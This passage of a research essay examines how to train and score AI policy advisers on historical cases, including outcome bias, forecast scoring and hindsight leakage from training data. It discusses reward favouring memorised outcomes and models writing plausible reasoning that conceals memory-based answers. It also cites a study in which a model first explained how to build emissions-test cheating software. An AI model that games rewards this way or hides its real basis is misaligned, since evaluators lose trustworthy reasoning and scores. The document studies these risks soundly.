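Most of these participants thought the outcome should count when judging a decision. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), the average answer was above 4. Only 44 leaned towards no, and they also showed the bias. A trainer who recruits raters online should therefore expect many of them to grade by outcome on purpose.

Baron and Hershey allow two legitimate uses of an outcome. A judge can treat it as a clue to what the decision-maker knew when there is no other way to find out. After an accident, for example, it is reasonable to suspect that somebody ignored a danger sign. There is little need for such clues with an AI adviser, because the trainer wrote the briefing and can read everything the adviser was given. People can also learn the odds from outcomes, but only over a series of similar decisions. In a single training case, therefore, whoever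 rates the reasoning should not see the outcome, and a formula can use it to score the forecasts.

### The option that officials did not take

Over a long series of decisions, outcomes could in principle show which kinds of advice work. But each episode shows only what followed the option officials chose. The Fed held its rate in September 2008, so there is no record of what would have followed a cut, and historians who argue about it have to construct competing accounts of what might have happened.

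Statisticians have a method for such gaps. They developed it for surveys, and internet companies use it to judge a new system for choosing advertisements from the records of the old one. It is called the inverse-propensity estimate, and "propensity" here means the probability that officials would make the choice they made, given what they knew. Applied to an adviser, it is:

estimated value = average over all cases of ([advice matches the choice made] × outcome ÷ probability of that choice)

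The square bracket equals 1 when the advice and the choice agree and 0 when they differ. The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Dividing by the probability corrects for how rarely an unusual choice appears in the record. If officials take an option one time in ten, an adviser who always recommends it will agree with them in about a tenth of the cases, so each of those cases counts as ten.

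Suppose an adviser recommends immediate devaluation in each of 20 currency crises. Each government had a 0.1 probability of devaluing, and 2 of the 20 did. If one devaluation succeeded and the other failed, the advice's estimated success rate is (1 ÷ 0.1 + 0 ÷ 0.1) ÷ 20 = 0.5. If both succeeded, it is (1 ÷ 0.1 + 1 ÷ 0.1) ÷ 20 = 1.0. The outcome of one devaluation therefore changes the estimate by 0.5, and the 18 crises without a devaluation add nothing to the sum.

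The method gives the right answer on average, but the estimate from a single set of 20 cases can be far off. If devaluation works half the time, the standard error, which is the typical size of the miss, is about 0.49. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 1,900 crises. The estimate can also exceed 1, which no success rate can do. Three successful devaluations among the 20 cases would give 1.5. A common correction divides by the total weight of the matching cases instead of by 20. In this example, it gives the share of devaluations that succeeded, which can't exceed 1 but still rests on two or three episodes.

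An adviser who agrees with officials gets a much steadier score. If it always recommends the option that governments choose with probability 0.9, each success adds only about 0.06 to the estimate. Unusual advice scores zero in most cases and occasionally scores very high. A trainer who compares many versions of an adviser and keeps the highest scorer will therefore tend to keep one that got lucky with a few unusual recommendations.

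If officials never tried an option, the method has no outcome to judge it by. Advice to take that option never matches what they did, so it scores zero, as if it had failed. If an adviser recommends untried options in 5 of the 20 crises, its estimate will average no more than 0.75, even if all its advice is excellent.

The probabilities are also hard to establish. An internet company knows how often its old system showed each advertisement because its engineers programmed the system, but a cabinet leaves no record of how likely it was to choose each policy. A trainer who puts the chance of devaluation at 0.2 when it was really 0.1 will halve the resulting estimate.

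Assuming that governments were equally likely to choose an option in every case can bias estimates of an adviser's success, because governments tend to choose drastic options when things are already bad. Suppose half of all currency crises are mild and end well 80% of the time, while the other half are severe and end well 30% of the time. Devaluing doesn't change either success rate. Governments devalue in 5% of mild crises and 35% of severe ones, which is 20% overall. A trainer who uses 20% for every case will, on average, estimate a success rate of 36% for an adviser who always recommends devaluing and 60% for one who never does. The true rate for both is 55%. The trainer can correct this only by knowing how severe each crisis looked to the government at the time, and can't do so if the finance minister devalued because of a rumour that nobody wrote down.

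### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose luck were the only difficulty. Good choices succeed 60% of the time and poor ones 45%, and a trainer initially thinks a particular choice is equally likely to be good or poor. If it succeeds, the chance that it was good rises from 50% to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.45) = 57%. If it fails, the chance falls to 42%. A reward that treats success as proof of a good choice therefore greatly overstates the evidence.

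Telling the two kinds of choice apart takes a large number of cases. The usual calculation looks for a sample with 80% power, meaning that a test would detect the real difference four times in five. It also limits false alarms to 5% when no difference exists, counting errors in either direction. The number of cases of each kind is then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ (0.6 − 0.45)² ≈ 170

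The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The middle term measures how widely single results scatter, and the last is the gap between the two success rates. The total is about 340 cases, roughly two thirds of the recorded international crises since 1918, which range from border clashes to world wars. If the gap were only five points, 60% against 55%, the test would need about 1,530 cases of each kind.

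Even these numbers are optimistic, because the formula assumes that cases are independent, and interest-rate decisions made just before the same recession are not independent. The formula also assumes that someone has already sorted the choices into good and poor.

Small samples are a problem for reinforcement learning even though it doesn't run a significance test. It learns from differences in average reward, and with a few dozen cases most of those differences will be due to luck. Pooling unlike decisions helps only if some habit improves outcomes in all of them. Asking when a piece of intelligence dates from might do so, but preferring blockades to air strikes probably wouldn't.

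### Scoring forecasts of the consequences

As in the Fed case, a trainer can avoid part of the problem by scoring the adviser's forecasts rather than its choice. One episode then provides many questions, on unemployment, prices, casualties or votes, although their answers are often related. The adviser has to give a number, such as 70%, so that no one can reinterpret the forecast later. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) points out that someone who says a result "might happen" could mean a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, and can later claim that it almost happened or that it still will.

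People can learn to forecast better. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) studied a four-year series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies. In *Developing expert political judgment*, they found that less than an hour of training improved participants' Brier scores by 6% to 11% over an untrained control group. Reinforcement learning could score a language model's forecasts in the same way many thousands of times.

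A trainer can score only the forecast for the option that officials chose. Suppose an adviser in September 2008 puts the chance of a deep recession at 70% if the Fed holds rates and 50% if it cuts them, so it recommends a cut. The Fed held, so what happened next is evidence about the 70% forecast. But the recommendation depends on the 20-point difference, and no event will ever test the 50% forecast. A trainer can discourage careless answers by asking for both forecasts without revealing which option officials chose, because the adviser then can't tell which one will be scored. This works only if the model hasn't already learned what the Fed did.

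An adviser that forecasts well can also give bad advice. In the invented currency crises, countries that devalued did well 36% of the time and those that didn't devalue did well 60% of the time, although devaluing had no effect on the outcome. An adviser that can't see how severe each crisis is will get its best Brier score by forecasting 36% and 60%. These forecasts are correct, but a minister who reads them as the effects of the two options will wrongly conclude that devaluation does serious harm.

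Forecasters have known about this gap between forecasting and advising for some time. In a class on forecasting that Edge (2015) published, the speaker said that the field had learned from tournaments to keep score and improve accuracy, but that tournaments were "at least two-thirds short" of a mechanism that could guide policy.

### Causal studies as the answer key

For some policies, researchers have estimated the effect by comparing many people or places with and without the policy. If a trainer uses such an estimate as the correct answer, luck in any one case affects the score much less.

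In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026), Yanjie He assembled 40 policies of this kind from economics and social science, each with at least one peer-reviewed study that used a randomised trial or a method meant to approximate one. In May 2026, four language models answered questions about each policy ten times in each of five prompt styles, for a total of 8,000 trials. For 26 of the policies, the models had to say whether something increased, decreased or did not change significantly. They were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

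Scores varied widely around that average, by model and by prompt. On these directional questions, GPT-5.2 scored 94.3% and the older GPT-4.1 scored 51.7%. All four models together scored 93.1% when the prompt told them to think step by step, but 34.2%, about the same as guessing, when it cited an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect. This last result is worrying for the intended use because officials often already have a consensus view when they consult an adviser. The other 14 policies had yes-or-no questions, on which the models scored 98.7%. But the right answer was "no" for at least 13 of them, so a model that always answered no would have done nearly as well.

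The answers in such a key aren't always settled. The models did worst, at 38%, on whether laws that let people carry concealed handguns raise or lower violent crime. The key's answer is that they raise it, based on the studies He considers most rigorous, but the paper acknowledges that researchers still debate the point. Part of the low score may therefore reflect that disagreement. A model trained on this key would lose reward each time it answered that the laws lower violent crime.

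He also chose policies prominent enough to appear in the models' training text, so a right answer may come from memory. However, the paper reports that the models did no better on heavily cited studies than on others. This is some evidence that they were reasoning, but a difference would be hard to detect with only 40 policies, all of them well known.

A causal study also estimates only the direction, and sometimes the size, of an average effect, while an official has to weigh that effect against cost and other aims in one particular place. One of the 40 cases is a finding that fining parents for collecting their children late from daycare made them come later still. An adviser whose decision date falls before that study could reasonably have expected fines to work, so marking it wrong would be hindsight leakage through the answer key. For some decisions, such as the blockade of Cuba in 1962,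 there is no comparable group to study.

### Rules for arguing about the alternative

Even when a decision happened only once, some arguments about the alternative are more disciplined than others. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin set out widely used rules for such arguments in a 1996 book on thought experiments in world politics. Whoever makes the claim should say exactly what would have been different and what would have followed. The change should alter as little of the real history as possible, and it should fit with the rest of the argument and with well-established theory and statistics. Ideally, the reasoning also implies something else that can be checked against the record.

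A quarter-point cut in September 2008 satisfies the rule about small changes, since the Fed's staff had listed one as an option the day before the meeting. A claim that wiser leadership would have prevented the crisis fails because it names no action. It is harder to judge whether a change fits with everything else that happened. A committee alarmed enough to cut rates that morning might also have acted differently towards AIG that evening, and then the interest rate would not be the only thing that changed.

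The political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng proposed that anyone who argues from data about an imagined case should check whether it lies among the observed cases or outside them. If a central bank has never moved its rate by more than three quarters of a point at a time, its record provides little evidence about a cut of three points. Two statistical models can fit that record equally well and predict opposite effects from such a cut. The same problem can arise with combinations of characteristics. If a data set includes rich democracies and poor dictatorships but no rich dictatorships, any conclusion about a rich dictatorship depends on the model's assumptions.

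A trainer could use these rules to throw out weak counterfactuals before scoring, but not to choose between the ones that remain. One economist can argue that a small cut would have calmed the markets in September 2008, and another that it would have looked like panic. Both arguments could pass every test on the list, and no later event will settle which was right.

### Simulated worlds

In a simulation, the trainer can return to the moment of decision and try the other option. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, used simulations in a programme called FOCUS. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts draft FOCUS BAA* gave July 2018 as the planned start. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* explains the motive. After a failure, agencies draw lessons by deciding what would have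 worked, and these lessons can become standard practice. Yet very little research had measured whether such claims were accurate or the lessons usually right. The same doubt applies to staff rides and case teaching.

Because nobody can rerun real history, hundreds of people in IARPA's FOCUS program made predictions about complex simulations in which outcomes could be checked. IARPA states that the program improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but the agency's summary includes no supporting figures.

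*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests AI forecasters in Freeciv, a turn-based strategy game in which players build and defend civilisations. The forecaster receives a report on the state of the game and answers questions about its future. The game then continues, and the benchmark scores the answers. Lee and colleagues chose a simulation partly because, in the real world, outcomes arrive slowly, extreme events are rare and counterfactual questions are hard to score.

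Reruns largely remove the shortage of cases. With a thousand runs of each option, the difference between success rates of 60% and 45% has a standard error of about two percentage points. The trainer can also test options that no government ever chose, and knows the probability of each choice because the trainer sets it.

However, the results hold only inside the simulation. Freeciv has fixed rules, and a model could do well by learning them without getting any better at advising a finance minister. A simulated economy would be closer to the real task, but its designers would have to decide how frightened banks and households behave, which is often what is in dispute. In September 2008 the Fed's staff had detailed models of the American economy but still forecast far too little unemployment for the following year. An adviser trained in a simulator built on those models would probably have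 made the same mistake.

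## How knowledge of the ending gets into a model's advice

A simulated economy has a clear advantage over a real crisis because no model can have learned its outcome beforehand, whereas models have usually learned how a real crisis ended. A model's training text probably includes the Fed's transcripts from September 2008, memoirs by people who were in the room and thousands of articles about the crash that followed. Even if a trainer builds a flawless briefing from papers written before the vote, the model will still have all of this to draw on.

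### Recalled outcomes, the mood of a period, and judges who know

In the simplest case, the model recalls the outcome. Asked in a case dated September 2008 whether unemployment will average more than 6.25% in 2009, it may retrieve the actual figure of 9.3%. Researchers test for such recall by asking about an outcome without supplying any information to forecast it from. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the model a company and a date, allows only the answers "up", "down" or "unknown", and adds together the probabilities the model assigns to "up" and "down". A total near one means that the model responds as if the outcome were known, and a total near zero means that it abstains. The measure doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

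Hindsight can also affect a model's advice when the model doesn't recall any particular outcome. In its training text, the words "September 2008" mostly appear near words such as crash, panic and bailout, so the date alone may make its advice more cautious. "Sarajevo, June 1914" or the name of a failed bank could have a similar effect. Asking the model what happened to unemployment wouldn't reveal this effect, because the effect doesn't depend on knowing the answer.

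Knowledge of the ending can also enter through the score. When scoring a recommendation requires a judgment of quality, trainers often use a second language model as the judge. That model's training data may include the outcome even if its prompt leaves it out. The judge may then score a memo that focuses on Washington Mutual above one that focuses on inflation because of how September 2008 turned out, but cite the memo's clarity or depth as the reason.

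*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) gives a reason to distrust such explanations. Model judges in that study favoured answers labelled with a recent date, but their written reasons seldom mentioned the date. The study tested date labels rather than known outcomes. Jhang's single-author preprint, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), comes closer by adapting Fischhoff's experiments to language models. In some runs, a model estimates how likely an outcome is. In others, it is told that the outcome happened and must estimate what it would have predicted from the situation alone, with or without an instruction to set the outcome aside. A trainer could test a prospective judge the same way before using it, preferably on invented episodes, since the judge may already know how real ones ended.

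Knowledge of the ending can also reach the model through the material it is given. The choice of facts for the briefing can reveal the outcome, as in the two versions written for the Fed's meeting. So can web search, if the adviser may use it. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) estimated that about 1.65% of its search results carried later information, but found no material effect on the scores.

### Why the reward strengthens memory

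Leakage in a test produces a misleading score, which a careful reader can discount. Leakage in training changes the model itself.

Suppose the event happened. A forecast of 0.98 based on memory of the event gets a Brier score of (0.98 − 1)² = 0.0004, and a forecast of 0.6 based on reasoning from the briefing gets (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. The same model can produce both forecasts on different attempts at the same case, and reinforcement learning will then favour the one based on memory. Under the idealised training formula used earlier for sycophancy, with the reward equal to minus the Brier score and β = 10, a model that relied on memory in half its answers before training would do so in 83% of them afterwards.

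A model that reasons carefully can't make up the difference on other cases. If 0.6 is the best estimate anyone could draw from such briefings, the event fails to happen four times in ten, and the expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, compared with 0.0004 every time for a model that remembers the outcome.

The model doesn't need to remember the outcome clearly to benefit. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe a leaked forecast as a blend of an honest forecast and the outcome:

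leaked forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

improvement in Brier score = b × w × (2 − w)

Here w measures how far memory pulls the forecast towards the outcome, from 0 (no pull) to 1 (full recall), and b is the Brier score of the honest forecast. If the event happened and w = 0.5, an honest forecast of 0.6 becomes 0.8. The Brier score then falls from 0.16 to 0.04, which is three quarters of the improvement that full recall would give. With w = 0.3, the fraction is 51%.

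The formula also shows that remembering the outcome improves the score most for episodes that surprised nearly everyone. If the honest forecast was 0.2 and the event happened anyway, b is 0.64, and the same half-memory improves the score by 0.48 instead of 0.12. These surprising episodes are also the ones that historians write about and that trainers can find good records for.

Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by further training two copies of one model on about 95 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. Both copies got the same text, except that the researchers removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. They randomly assigned each question between 0 and 64 documents. With no documents, the two copies scored about the same. One document improved the informed copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents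 improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted most of these differences well but overstated the gain on the hardest questions, where the model made less use of the outcomes in its training text. The experiment used one base model and a light form of further training, so the exact sizes may not carry over to other models.

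An adviser that has learned to rely on remembered outcomes has none to draw on when an official asks about a new crisis. It might go back to cautious reasoning, or it might keep the confident manner that scored well in training. If it gives a probability of 98% to events whose real chance is 60%, its expected Brier score is 0.38, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%.

Reinforcement learning had improved Qwen models' scores on a popular set of math problems in ways that it did not for Llama models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the suspicion that Qwen's training text had contained the problems. A Qwen model shown only the first 40% of each problem's text still gave the correct final answer 41.2% of the time. A higher score after training on such problems is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning. The study supports the same worry about historical cases,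 but only by analogy.

### Telling a model to forget

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model to "answer as if today were 1 January 2023 and you knew nothing later". Researchers call the result simulated ignorance, as distinct from true ignorance, in which the model's training text ends before the outcome. If the instruction works, a model should forecast equally well in both states on equally hard questions.

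Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on nine models with about 470 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 of the questions had resolved before the earliest model's knowledge cutoff, so the answers were probably in every model's training data. The rest resolved after the latest cutoff. Each model answered every question three times under each of four prompts, which varied in whether they imposed the 2023 date and whether they asked for step-by-step reasoning.

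The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the old questions and the new ones, but results varied widely by subject. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions and only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn the outcomes of elections and wars more deeply because those events get so much coverage. They didn't test that explanation, but the 33% figure is still discouraging for anyone who wants to train a policy adviser this way.

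Asking for step-by-step reasoning changed little once the instruction was in place. An automatic audit found no reference to later events in 98.8% of the explanations from reasoning models and 98.2% of those from other models. Reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length. They had the larger remaining gap, 0.097 on the Brier scale against 0.067. Li and colleagues think that reinforcement learning, by rewarding both acceptable-looking reasoning and correct answers, has taught these models to write plausible reasoning for answers they already have. This is an interpretation, since the study did not train any models.

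Two of their examples show how hard it is to judge a single answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 1.00 that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and cited ratifications by Turkey and Hungary that came after the imposed date, which an auditor would catch. A larger Gemini model, asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, mentioned a historical rate of 10–20% and then answered 4%. That answer was close to what happened, and the reasoning contained nothing from after the imposed date. A reader can't tell from the text whether memory of the outcome lowered the figure or the model made a sensible adjustment for that particular war.

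To test whether the newer questions were simply harder, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions, which resolved in the last three months of 2024. GPT-5.1, whose cutoff was September 2024, scored 0.204. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose cutoff the paper gives as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another, scored 0.136. On questions whose outcomes neither model could have known, DeepSeek was slightly worse, at 0.23 against 0.21. Human forecasters on Metaculus also found the old and new questions about equally hard. Their early forecasts scored 0.232 on the old questions and 0.243 on the new ones, whereas the models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. The models' gap of 0.13 is about twice the gaps the study reports under the instruction, so it was probably measured without the instruction.

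The comparison answers the objection about difficulty, but DeepSeek's lead of 0.068 over GPT-5.1 could still come partly from more recent background knowledge rather than memory of the answers. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that no model could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions, probably because models know more about the state of the world close to their cutoffs. The difference was as large as 0.061, which is similar to DeepSeek's lead. This matters less for a training case than for a test of forecasting skill, because if the decision date is January 2023, background knowledge from the autumn of 2024 is hindsight too.

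An earlier study, *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), explains where instructions fail. Like Li and colleagues' paper, it appeared at a peer-reviewed conference. The study used prompts to give models an earlier cutoff date, then tested them with three types of question. Some asked directly about something that had changed since the cutoff, such as who was president. Others asked for the meaning of a word that had since gained a new one. The hardest asked about something that a later event had affected, but did not mention the event. For example, one question with a 2018 cutoff asked in which year the Tokyo Olympics would take place. The right answer is 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay the games to 2021.

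The instruction worked for about 82.5% of the direct questions, 70% of the words and 19.2% of the questions with a hidden dependence on later events. Requests for policy advice mostly resemble the last group. An official in September 2008 would ask whether to cut interest rates, without mentioning the collapse described in the model's training data.

On those hardest questions, reasoning models did much better than the others, which is the opposite of what Li and colleagues found. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 70% of them, compared with about 15% for DeepSeek-V3. The two studies define success differently, which may explain the conflict. To pass the Olympics question, a model only has to work out what someone in 2018 would have expected, and long reasoning helps it do that. A probability forecast is a stricter test because a slight influence from memory can move the forecast from 70% to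 80% without making it look wrong.

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to improve the instruction itself by having the model write two short sentences before answering, first one restating its cutoff date and then one listing relevant facts with their years. On the questions with a hidden dependence, GPT-4o chose the answer appropriate to the cutoff 66.4% of the time with both sentences, up from 50.5% with the plain instruction. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 39.0% to 58.6%. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step lowered its rate to 25.1%, perhaps because longer reasoning brings up facts from after the cutoff.

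These rates depend heavily on how researchers choose and present the questions. The 2025 study used a looser criterion, counting any change of answer as a success. By that criterion, the same plain instruction worked on GPT-4o 14.4% of the time in that study and 56.7% of the time in the newer test. Asai and colleagues had kept only questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff, which may explain some of the difference.

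They also built a test from 900 historical events, from the thirteenth century to the present. The model had to pretend it was living up to nine years before an event and say whether the event had ever occurred. The plain instruction succeeded 72.0% of the time with Llama 3.3 70B, and the two additions raised this to 89.5%. Since the right answer under a cutoff is always "no", the test measures how reliably a model will deny an event. It gives little evidence about whether knowing of the event still affects the model's other answers, as knowing the ending affected those of Fischhoff's students.

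During training, the reward also works against the instruction. An answer influenced by some memory of later events will usually score better than one that obeys the instruction completely, so each update reinforces that influence. If the trainer penalises explanations that mention later events, training will favour answers that use the memory without revealing it in the explanation. A better prompt could therefore work well at first but less well as training continues.

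### What a date sets off

Jia's *HindsightBench* (July 2026) tests how much a date alone changes what a model recommends. Jia used the 258 monthly snapshots of the American economy described earlier, which run from January 2005 to June 2026, and asked 15 models to write eight trading hypotheses for each month, every one with a direction. "Bearish" means that the model expects prices to fall. Each snapshot came in four versions:

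| Version | What the model received |
|---|---|
| Revealed | the economic figures, the date and other context from the time |
| Date only | the figures and the date |
| Masked | the figures, without the date or context that would identify it |
| Wrong date | the figures under a false date, 66 months away from the true one |

Jia then compared the share of bearish hypotheses in 11 crisis months, such as October 2008 and March 2020, with the share in the 36 months of three calm years. Even with the date masked, a model should produce a larger share of bearish hypotheses in the crisis months, because the figures are worse. If the difference is larger with the date shown than with it masked, the date has added something that the figures did not supply.

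It grew by 21.5 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 32.6 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 41.6 for a DeepSeek model. The increase was statistically clear in all six models from 2026 and four of the five from 2025, but in none of the three 2024 models for which Jia could measure it. Size doesn't explain the pattern, since a small 2026 model showed the effect and a 70-billion-parameter model from 2024 did not. Jia couldn't establish what had changed in training. In GPT-5.4-mini, the surrounding context had a larger effect than the date (19.4 points against 14.4), so removing only the date would have left most of the leak.

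The most striking result came from the wrong-date version, in which figures from a calm month could be labeled as coming from a month in the financial crisis, or the reverse. Jia scored the same answers by both the false and the true dates. For ten of the models, the gloom clearly shifted with the false date. The shift was 49.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 45.0 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 16.1 for GPT-5.5. In the most affected models, 86% to 100% of the answers mentioned the false year, and some referred to events of that period. Models seem to accept a false date readily, even though they can't reliably ignore what happened after a given date.

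The result shows that knowledge of a period can override the evidence in a briefing, but not that all of this knowledge is hindsight. An adviser in October 2008 knew the date and knew that Lehman had failed, and had good reason to be more pessimistic than a page of economic figures would suggest. The comparison can't separate the model's knowledge of the months before October 2008 from its knowledge of the months after. A pessimistic answer also doesn't necessarily come from recalling the outcome. One of the crisis months was April 2020, after which American share prices rose strongly, so recalling the market's recovery should have led to an optimistic answer.

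Jia also measured when each model's memory of outcomes ends. Each prompt named only a month and asked which way the market had gone, 20 times for most models. The measured cutoff is the last month for which the model named a direction in more than a tenth of its answers. Three small models only guessed, so the method could not find a cutoff for them. For the other twelve, the cutoffs ran from December 2023 to October 2025. Developers had published official cutoffs for seven of these models. The measured cutoff was earlier than the official one for five of them, by as much as eight months, the same for one, and a month later for one.

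Relying on these measured dates to decide which recent episodes are safe would be risky, as GPT-5.5 shows. Jia measured its cutoff at June 2025, but OpenAI's documented date is December 2025. Using questions from a forecasting benchmark, Zhang and Stadie found that GPT-5.5's advantage over other forecasts dropped abruptly at December 2025, by 0.078 on the Brier scale. That suggests the model had retained information about outcomes from the months between the two dates, even if it could no longer identify the market's direction. When the two dates disagree, the later one is the safer boundary.

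*HindsightBench* is a single-author preprint with no sign of peer review, though Jia published the prompts, the transcripts and a plan fixed before most of the runs. A full set of tests cost $19 to $30 for each of two mid-priced models, so a trainer could afford to repeat it. That would be wise, because the results depend on technical settings. When Jia ran the same Qwen model at a higher numerical precision, the effect of the date fell from 19.3 points to 5.6 and was no longer statistically clear.

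### Memory that may never reach the forecast

*Reading or Remembering?* (November 2026), another preprint with no sign of peer review, tests whether remembering past growth improves a model's forecasts. Arunkumar and colleagues tested seven openly available models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, all released in 2024. For each of the 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024, they asked every model whether the first official estimate of American growth had been above or below 2%. The prompt named the quarter but gave no other information about it.

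They scored the answers by the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one. Guessing should give 0.5. They also put the same questions to time-locked models, which are trained only on text from before a fixed date. When each question went to a version whose training text ended before the answer was known, the score was 0.48. But a single version with text ending in 2011 scored 0.64 over all 100 quarters, and 0.60 on those from 2012 onwards, whose outcomes it could not have known. Strong and weak growth come in runs of years, so a model with a vague tendency to say "above" for some dates can score well without remembering the outcome.

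A score of 0.6 on such a test is therefore poor evidence of memory, and researchers who compare models with 0.5 will find leakage where there is none. The seven modern models scored between 0.66 and 0.83. Six of them did clearly better than the time-locked models on the same questions, even after a correction for seven comparisons. They mostly seemed to remember which years had been strong, and the data could not show whether they knew individual quarters. After the correction, none of the seven did clearly better than a small time-locked model whose training text ran to the end of 2024 and so could have included the answers.

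The researchers then tested whether this memory affected forecasts. For each of the 150 monthly dates described earlier, from 2012 to 2024, each model read the Fed's latest statement or minutes and rated five features of the text, such as how worried the committee seemed about inflation. The forecasting program combined these ratings with the vintage data to forecast growth for the current quarter. If the modern models were using their memory, forecasts made with their ratings should have been more accurate than those made with ratings from time-locked models.

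The test detected no such gain. With ratings from models that could have known the outcome, the typical forecast error ranged from 0.9% larger to 3.4% smaller. When 2021 was left out, the error was larger with these models' ratings in every comparison. But the test could reliably detect only improvements of at least 8.8% to 13.1%, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The forecasting program was also poorly suited to finding one, because without any text it forecast growth no better than the running average of past growth did.

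The task may explain part of the result. Each model had to describe a document, and the program did the forecasting, so a model's memory of later growth could affect the forecast only indirectly. Memory can affect an adviser's forecasts much more directly when the adviser states its own probabilities. The models tested were also small and two years old, and larger ones probably remember more.

### From forecasts to policy choices

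A model's memory of past outcomes doesn't always change its advice, even when a test can detect that memory. In Jia's study, Llama 3.1 70B correctly recalled the market's direction for 68% of past months, but seeing the date had no clear effect on its hypotheses. Qwen3.6-27B scored 72% on the same recall test, but seeing the date changed its answers by 19.3 points. A trainer could not have detected this difference from the recall scores alone.

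Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, propose splitting a model's explanation into separate claims, estimating how much each claim moved the prediction, and calculating what share of the total influence came from claims that rely on later information. This measure would let a trainer ignore a stray reference to the future that had no effect on the advice. But it can only assess what the model writes down, and Li and colleagues found leaked forecasts whose explanations contained nothing to flag.

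Tests of the largest models have so far been largely inconclusive. Zhang and Stadie looked for a sudden drop in performance at the cutoffs of four leading models. When they compared models from different developers, they found no significant drop at any model's own cutoff. They found one in GPT-5.5 only when they compared it with archived forecasts by other OpenAI models. The smallest drop that the comparisons between developers could reliably detect was between 0.05 and 0.11. In their experiment with planted documents, even 64 documents per question improved scores by only 0.063, so these comparisons could easily have missed a real leak of that size.

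Nearly all of this evidence concerns share prices, bond yields and economic growth. The Metaculus questions in Li and colleagues' study come closest to policy, and the instruction to forget worked worst on those about politics. But even these questions ask what will happen, not what a government should do. Arunkumar and colleagues ran one test on policy decisions, asking whether the Fed had raised or lowered its rate on each of 74 dates when the rate changed. Some modern models scored as high as 0.95. But a family of time-locked models scored 0.79 on the 31 dates it could be tested on, and the researchers couldn't identify why, so they drew no conclusion from the test.

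A recommendation may also be influenced by a kind of memory that these tests don't measure. A model trained on histories of 2008 has been exposed to both the outcome and years of argument over who was to blame. It may recommend a rate cut because disaster followed the Fed's decision to hold rates, or because critics later said the Fed should have cut. Neither shows that a cut would have worked. When advising on a famous failure, such a model would tend to oppose whatever officials did, and a judge familiar with the same histories would tend to approve of that advice.

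A trainer could cheaply test for this with Jia's method by giving the September 2008 case to a model 100 times with the date and names and 100 times without them, then counting how often it recommends a cut. If the share rose from 30% without them to 60% with them, the difference would have a standard error of about seven points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. The trainer would still have to work out how much of the change came from hindsight, because the date also lets the model use facts the committee legitimately had, such as the rescue of the investment bank Bear Stearns that March. A time-locked model, trained only on text up to the day before the meeting, would have information about Bear Stearns but not about the crash, so it would be a better comparison if one of similar ability exists.

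## Ways to keep the ending from the model

A model told to forget the outcome can still recognise the episode and has the outcome in its memory. A trainer can go further by disguising the episode, penalising the model for using its memory of the outcome, using a model whose training text stops before the outcome, or choosing an episode that happened after the training text stops. None of these methods corrects a briefing whose author chose the facts with hindsight.

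### Disguising the episode

Researchers tried disguising historical events from people long before language models existed. In *An Attempt to Simulate the Outbreak of World War I* (1967), the political scientists Charles and Margaret Hermann had people play the governments in a disguised version of July 1914. An exercise like this depends on players not recognising the crisis, because those who do can steer away from a war they know is coming. Organisers therefore need to ask everyone afterwards what they thought they were playing. It is harder to disguise the crisis from a language model than from a student, because the model's training data probably includes many accounts of July 1914. A murdered heir, an ultimatum with a short deadline and two rival alliances would be enough for the model to identify the episode.

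Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced emissions only while the test was running. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned this case into a request for advice from the head of an unnamed carmaker's engineering team, who was considering such software. The request left out the year and all names so that the language model answering it would not retrieve the history. The model first explained how to build the software. The researchers then had a language model project what might follow from that advice, and the projection included a regulatory investigation and a public outcry. Given this projection, the model strongly advised against the plan.

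Sun and colleagues present the case as a sign that simulated consequences can match real ones. But the disguise removed only the names and kept the feature that made the scandal famous, so a model that had read about Volkswagen could have described the regulators and the outcry from memory. The unhelpful first answer doesn't rule this out, since a model may know about a scandal and mention it only when asked what happens next. The case study also covers only one episode and doesn't test whether the model recognised it.

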